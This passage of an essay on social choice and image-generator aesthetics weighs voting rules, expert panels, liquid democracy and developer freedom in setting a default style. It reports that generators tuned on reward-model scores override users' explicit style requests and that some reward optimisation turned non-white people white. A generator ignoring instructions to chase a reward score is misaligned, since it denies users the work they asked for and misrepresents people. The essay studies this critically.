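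It also matters how many people actually change the default. In the fashion example, with its 60–40 split between the photograph and the drawing, let s be the share of dissatisfied users who switch to the other style. The average values are then

default is the photograph: 0.6 + 0.4 × s

default is the drawing: 0.4 + 0.6 × s

The difference is 0.2 × (1 − s), where s is the share of dissatisfied users who switch. If 90% switch, the choice of default changes the average by only 0.02. If 5% switch, it changes the average by 0.19, nearly as much as if nobody could switch.

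So a weaker form of Estlund's objection applies to a product. Evidence that a panel judges well doesn't by itself show that the panel should choose for other people. The developer needs a further reason, for example that users picked the judges, or that they like the results and can easily get something else.

### Equal votes

Giving every user an equal vote avoids telling anyone that their taste is worse. Estlund makes a similar case for democracy, that it avoids invidious comparisons between supposedly wiser and less wise citizens.

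However, equal votes don't determine the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, which we can treat as three styles.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Photograph | Gouache | Ink |
| 4 | Photograph | Ink | Gouache |
| 9 | Gouache | Ink | Photograph |
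| 4 | Ink | Photograph | Gouache |
| 2 | Ink | Gouache | Photograph |

Under Borda count, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, ink wins with 25 points to gouache's 24 and the photograph's 20. Instant runoff eliminates ink because it has the fewest first choices, and the photograph then beats gouache 12 votes to 11.

A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Voters prefer the photograph to gouache by 12 to 11, gouache to ink by 13 to 10, and ink to the photograph by 15 to 8. These majorities form a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and gouache wins.

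All three rules treat the voters equally, yet each picks a different style, so whoever chooses the rule influences the default without casting a vote. No rule is perfect, either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a single voter dictates the result of any rule that always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

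The choice of rule affects which default users get, though in practice it may look like a technical detail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which replaces Borda count with a count of majority wins. In the fashion example, this changes the default from a bland, glossy compromise to a bold photograph that ignores the preferences of 40% of users.

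If fairness were all that mattered, we could flip a coin. Estlund raises this as a problem for people who value democracy only because it is fair. We wouldn't accept laws chosen by coin flip, he thinks, partly because we expect people's opinions to do better than chance. But there may be no better answer to the choice between a photograph and a gouache, so a lottery is a more reasonable way to choose a style than a law. (It would be a bad way to choose how many legs the cat has.)

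Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could vary its answers to controversial questions for the sake of fairness. They also mention voting rules that select a small set of options instead of one winner, which would suit a generator that returns four pictures at a time.

### Judges whom people choose

The best argument for letting a panel of qualified judges set the default is that they notice faults other people miss, so users may end up with better pictures even if they couldn't say what was wrong with the others. But users can't vote out a bad panel, and may not know it exists.

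They may also have reason to trust different judges. *Authority and Expertise* argues that, in politics, citizens of a diverse society normally either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones. This seems at least as likely to be true of taste. A person who wants to learn about drawing and one who follows fashion would sensibly consult different critics.

Liquid democracy, one of the procedures Conitzer and colleagues discuss, would give judges extra weight without the expert/boss fallacy. People can cast their own vote or delegate it to someone else, who may delegate it again. If 30 users delegate to an illustrator, she casts 31 votes. Her extra weight comes from the people who chose her, much as a doctor's right to operate comes from the patient. But a famous illustrator could collect so many votes that the default becomes one person's taste again.

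### The user's request and the developer's freedom

Guo and colleagues argue that people increasingly use image generators as creative tools, so a generator should carry out its user's intentions, as Photoshop does. This is a strong argument for following explicit requests, but it doesn't cover prompts that leave the style open. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences in those cases, as long as the user can override them.

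The developer could ask each new user what they like. Even an annoying question is worthwhile if the answer holds for many pictures. But users whose favourite is already the default gain nothing from answering, and someone who likes photographs may want a drawing next time. Personalised models also need a default for users whose tastes are still unknown.

Developers have their own claim, like that of a magazine editor. An editor chooses the photographs without polling readers, and readers who dislike them can buy another magazine. If every developer had to set the default by the same vote, their models might look alike, and the people who lost the vote would have no alternative. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) also favour many AI systems that serve different ends, though they want everyone with a relevant stake to agree on the standards for each system's role. A tool for picture books and a tool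 for news illustrations could then legitimately have different defaults.

Users' freedom to leave is a weaker defence when they have few real alternatives. Companies that filter images with the same aesthetic predictor, or tune models on votes from the same public sites, may arrive at the same look without agreeing to. Even when models differ, a designer whose employer pays for only one generator can't easily switch.

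### People who don't use the model

Conitzer and colleagues say that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. Developers can't ask everyone, but they could select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Others would have to speak for small children. A vote among users doesn't meet this standard because it leaves out the people shown in generated pictures and the artists whose work trained the model.

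People who are affected by a generator but don't use it can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of an AI surveillance system, which is safe only if both the people who run it and the people it watches could accept it. Similarly, the way a generator portrays Nigerian doctors affects even those who have never used it.

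But a vote on the default is a poor way to meet many of their claims. Artists usually complain about permission, payment or lost work, and a say in how images look addresses none of these. If an artist's style won the vote, the generator might compete with her even more directly.

Giving everyone affected a veto would be worse, since almost any style annoys somebody. Similarly, Estlund rejects unanimity in real politics because one unreasonable person could block any change. It makes more sense to use serious claims to limit every default, and to let users and developers choose within those limits.

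### Reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues think a universal aesthetic also affects users, perhaps without their noticing. Developers align a model with general taste, and the model then aligns its users with that taste. Guo and colleagues call this reversed alignment.

In a poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the process into two loops. In the private loop, a user asks for blur, decay or grief and gets something glossy. The user implicitly learns that good pictures look like this, and adjusts. In the public loop, glossy pictures fill people's feeds and come to seem normal. People then vote for more of them, and developers train the next model on those votes.

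The evidence covers only the beginning of this argument.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward models favour polished pictures even when the prompt asks for something else | Good, from several tests |
| Generators tuned on these scores override requests | Good for some models, but Nano Banana followed nearly every request |
| Users change their taste to match the output | Conjecture |
| Polished pictures online change other people's taste | Conjecture |
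| Their votes make the next model more polished | Conjecture |

For the first step, Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one with the effect and one without. A generator made a clean picture from the caption without the effect. HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture, using the caption with the effect as the prompt for both. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, although it lacked the effect. The scores for famous paintings did not come from comparing two pictures on the same prompt in this way.

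The later steps are harder to establish because people can change their behaviour without changing their taste. A user who stops asking DanceFlux for blur may have learned only that DanceFlux is bad at it. She might still want blur and get it from another generator or a camera.

Vote shares can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of a site's 100 voters like the glossy look. If half of the other 40 get fed up and leave, support for the look rises from 60% to 75%. A developer who compared the two votes might think the site's users had come to like it more.

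To test the theory, a developer could randomly give new users either a glossy default or a varied one for six months. All of them, including any who quit, would choose between the same kinds of pictures before and after. If the first group's choices shifted more towards glossy pictures than the second group's, that would be evidence of reversed alignment. Their choices might instead shift away from gloss, as Hume's warning about showy beauty would suggest.

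Developers' goals can change even if users' tastes don't. Guo and colleagues draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure, such as a step count or likes, replaces the richer value it was supposed to track. A team that wants beautiful pictures may end up wanting high reward scores instead. *The message hidden within the pattern* applies Nguyen's idea more broadly, arguing that people are already simplifying their values in ways that make those values easier for machines to satisfy.

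Users can object to a generator that ignores clear instructions without relying on any of this. A user who asked for a grim anti-war picture and got a pretty one already has reason to complain, whether or not her taste later changes.

### Should a model share our taste at all?

The claimants so far have disagreed about whose taste a model should match, but Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that we shouldn't want AI to match human aesthetic values completely. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#14 Alice Helliwell*), she says that a system which always gave us what we think we want might leave no room for anything like van Gogh, whose paintings people came to value only later. She adds that AI might also produce qualities that nobody has valued before, such as the extra fingers and misplaced features in some AI images, which a few artists found interesting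 because a human wouldn't fail in that way.

This argument counts against both perfect obedience to the user and a universal aesthetic. But it does not support DanceFlux, which departs from the user's request in order to produce what most people already like.

We remember van Gogh because people changed their minds about him, but most pictures that everyone dislikes stay disliked, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones will be exceptions. As with personalised models, a generator could limit the risk to one picture in four, as long as it still followed the prompt. Helliwell points out that people can stop using today's tools if they don't like the results, and her paper is mainly about future systems that might be harder to switch off.

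She also thinks alignment matters more when an aesthetic choice has ethical consequences.

### When is it only taste?

If the default is soft light, people who prefer hard light usually just get pictures they like less. A default that favours certain faces can do more harm, since optimising for some reward models turned people of other races into white people. A Black couple who ask for a picture of a wedding and keep getting white couples have a different complaint from someone who dislikes the style, because they have been left out.

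The experiments on reward models don't show whether such pictures change how viewers treat real people. If the pictures do, the case for limits is stronger, but the couple's complaint doesn't depend on that effect.

Estlund distinguishes between qualified and disqualified points of view. If some raters prefer white faces because they think white people are superior, their preference should be disqualified rather than left for other raters to outvote. A developer can rarely tell a rater's motive from a single vote, because the rater may have chosen the white face for its sharper eyes. Across thousands of votes, however, the developer can measure a preference for one group and correct the scores.

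The same feature may be harmless in one picture and harmful in another. Soft light is fine on a pizza, but it can make a bombed street look pleasant, and some lighting makes dark skin look paler. A developer could check for harm by changing one feature at a time and asking whether anyone would be worse off, apart from liking the picture less. If nobody would, the choice can be left to taste.

### Procedures a developer could adopt

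Developers can make the choice of default more open without first settling which claimant is right. The poster calls for transparency, diverse raters and a control that lets users set how strongly general preferences affect a picture. The table compares these with other procedures.

| Procedure | What it helps with | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Publish who the raters were | Outsiders can see which groups are missing | Which raters should count |
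| Report results by group | Shows who is badly served despite a good average | How to weigh one group against another |
| Let users set the strength of the default look | People who dislike it can reduce it | What everyone else gets |
| Consult a representative panel | Includes people who don't use the model | Which population and which voting rule |
| Publish how many users change the default | Shows whether people use their freedom to change it | Why the others don't |

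Disclosure can help outsiders object to a developer's choice of raters. Guo and colleagues could criticise the choice of HPSv3's raters because Ma and colleagues had published the raters' ages and screening process. To be useful, a disclosure should also cover how the developer recruited the raters, what instructions it gave them, how many it rejected, and what share of the votes came from the most active ones.

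Reporting by group matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of a group of 800 people would use a model's pictures and only 40% of another group of 200 would, the overall figure is still 80%. But small groups need extra raters. A representative panel of 1,000 people includes only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, which gives a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points for that group. With 400 raters from the group, the margin falls to about 5 points. The developer can then give these raters less weight in the overall average, so that the group doesn't count for more than its share of the population.

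Grouping people by nationality, age and gender isn't enough for such a report, since people within each group often have different tastes. The developer should also group people by the pictures they choose, which would show, for example, whether those who like line drawings are satisfied with the default.

Conitzer and colleagues expect broader consultation to make AI systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. The gain in accuracy applies to questions of fact, so it won't help much in choosing between a photograph and a gouache. As for acceptance, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowdsourcing and human feedback can look democratic without giving people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the result. If they disagree only about style, being able to change the default easily may be reason enough. But that doesn't help someone who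 objects to how other people's pictures portray them, so a panel that reviews faces should include people from the groups shown, whether or not they use the model.
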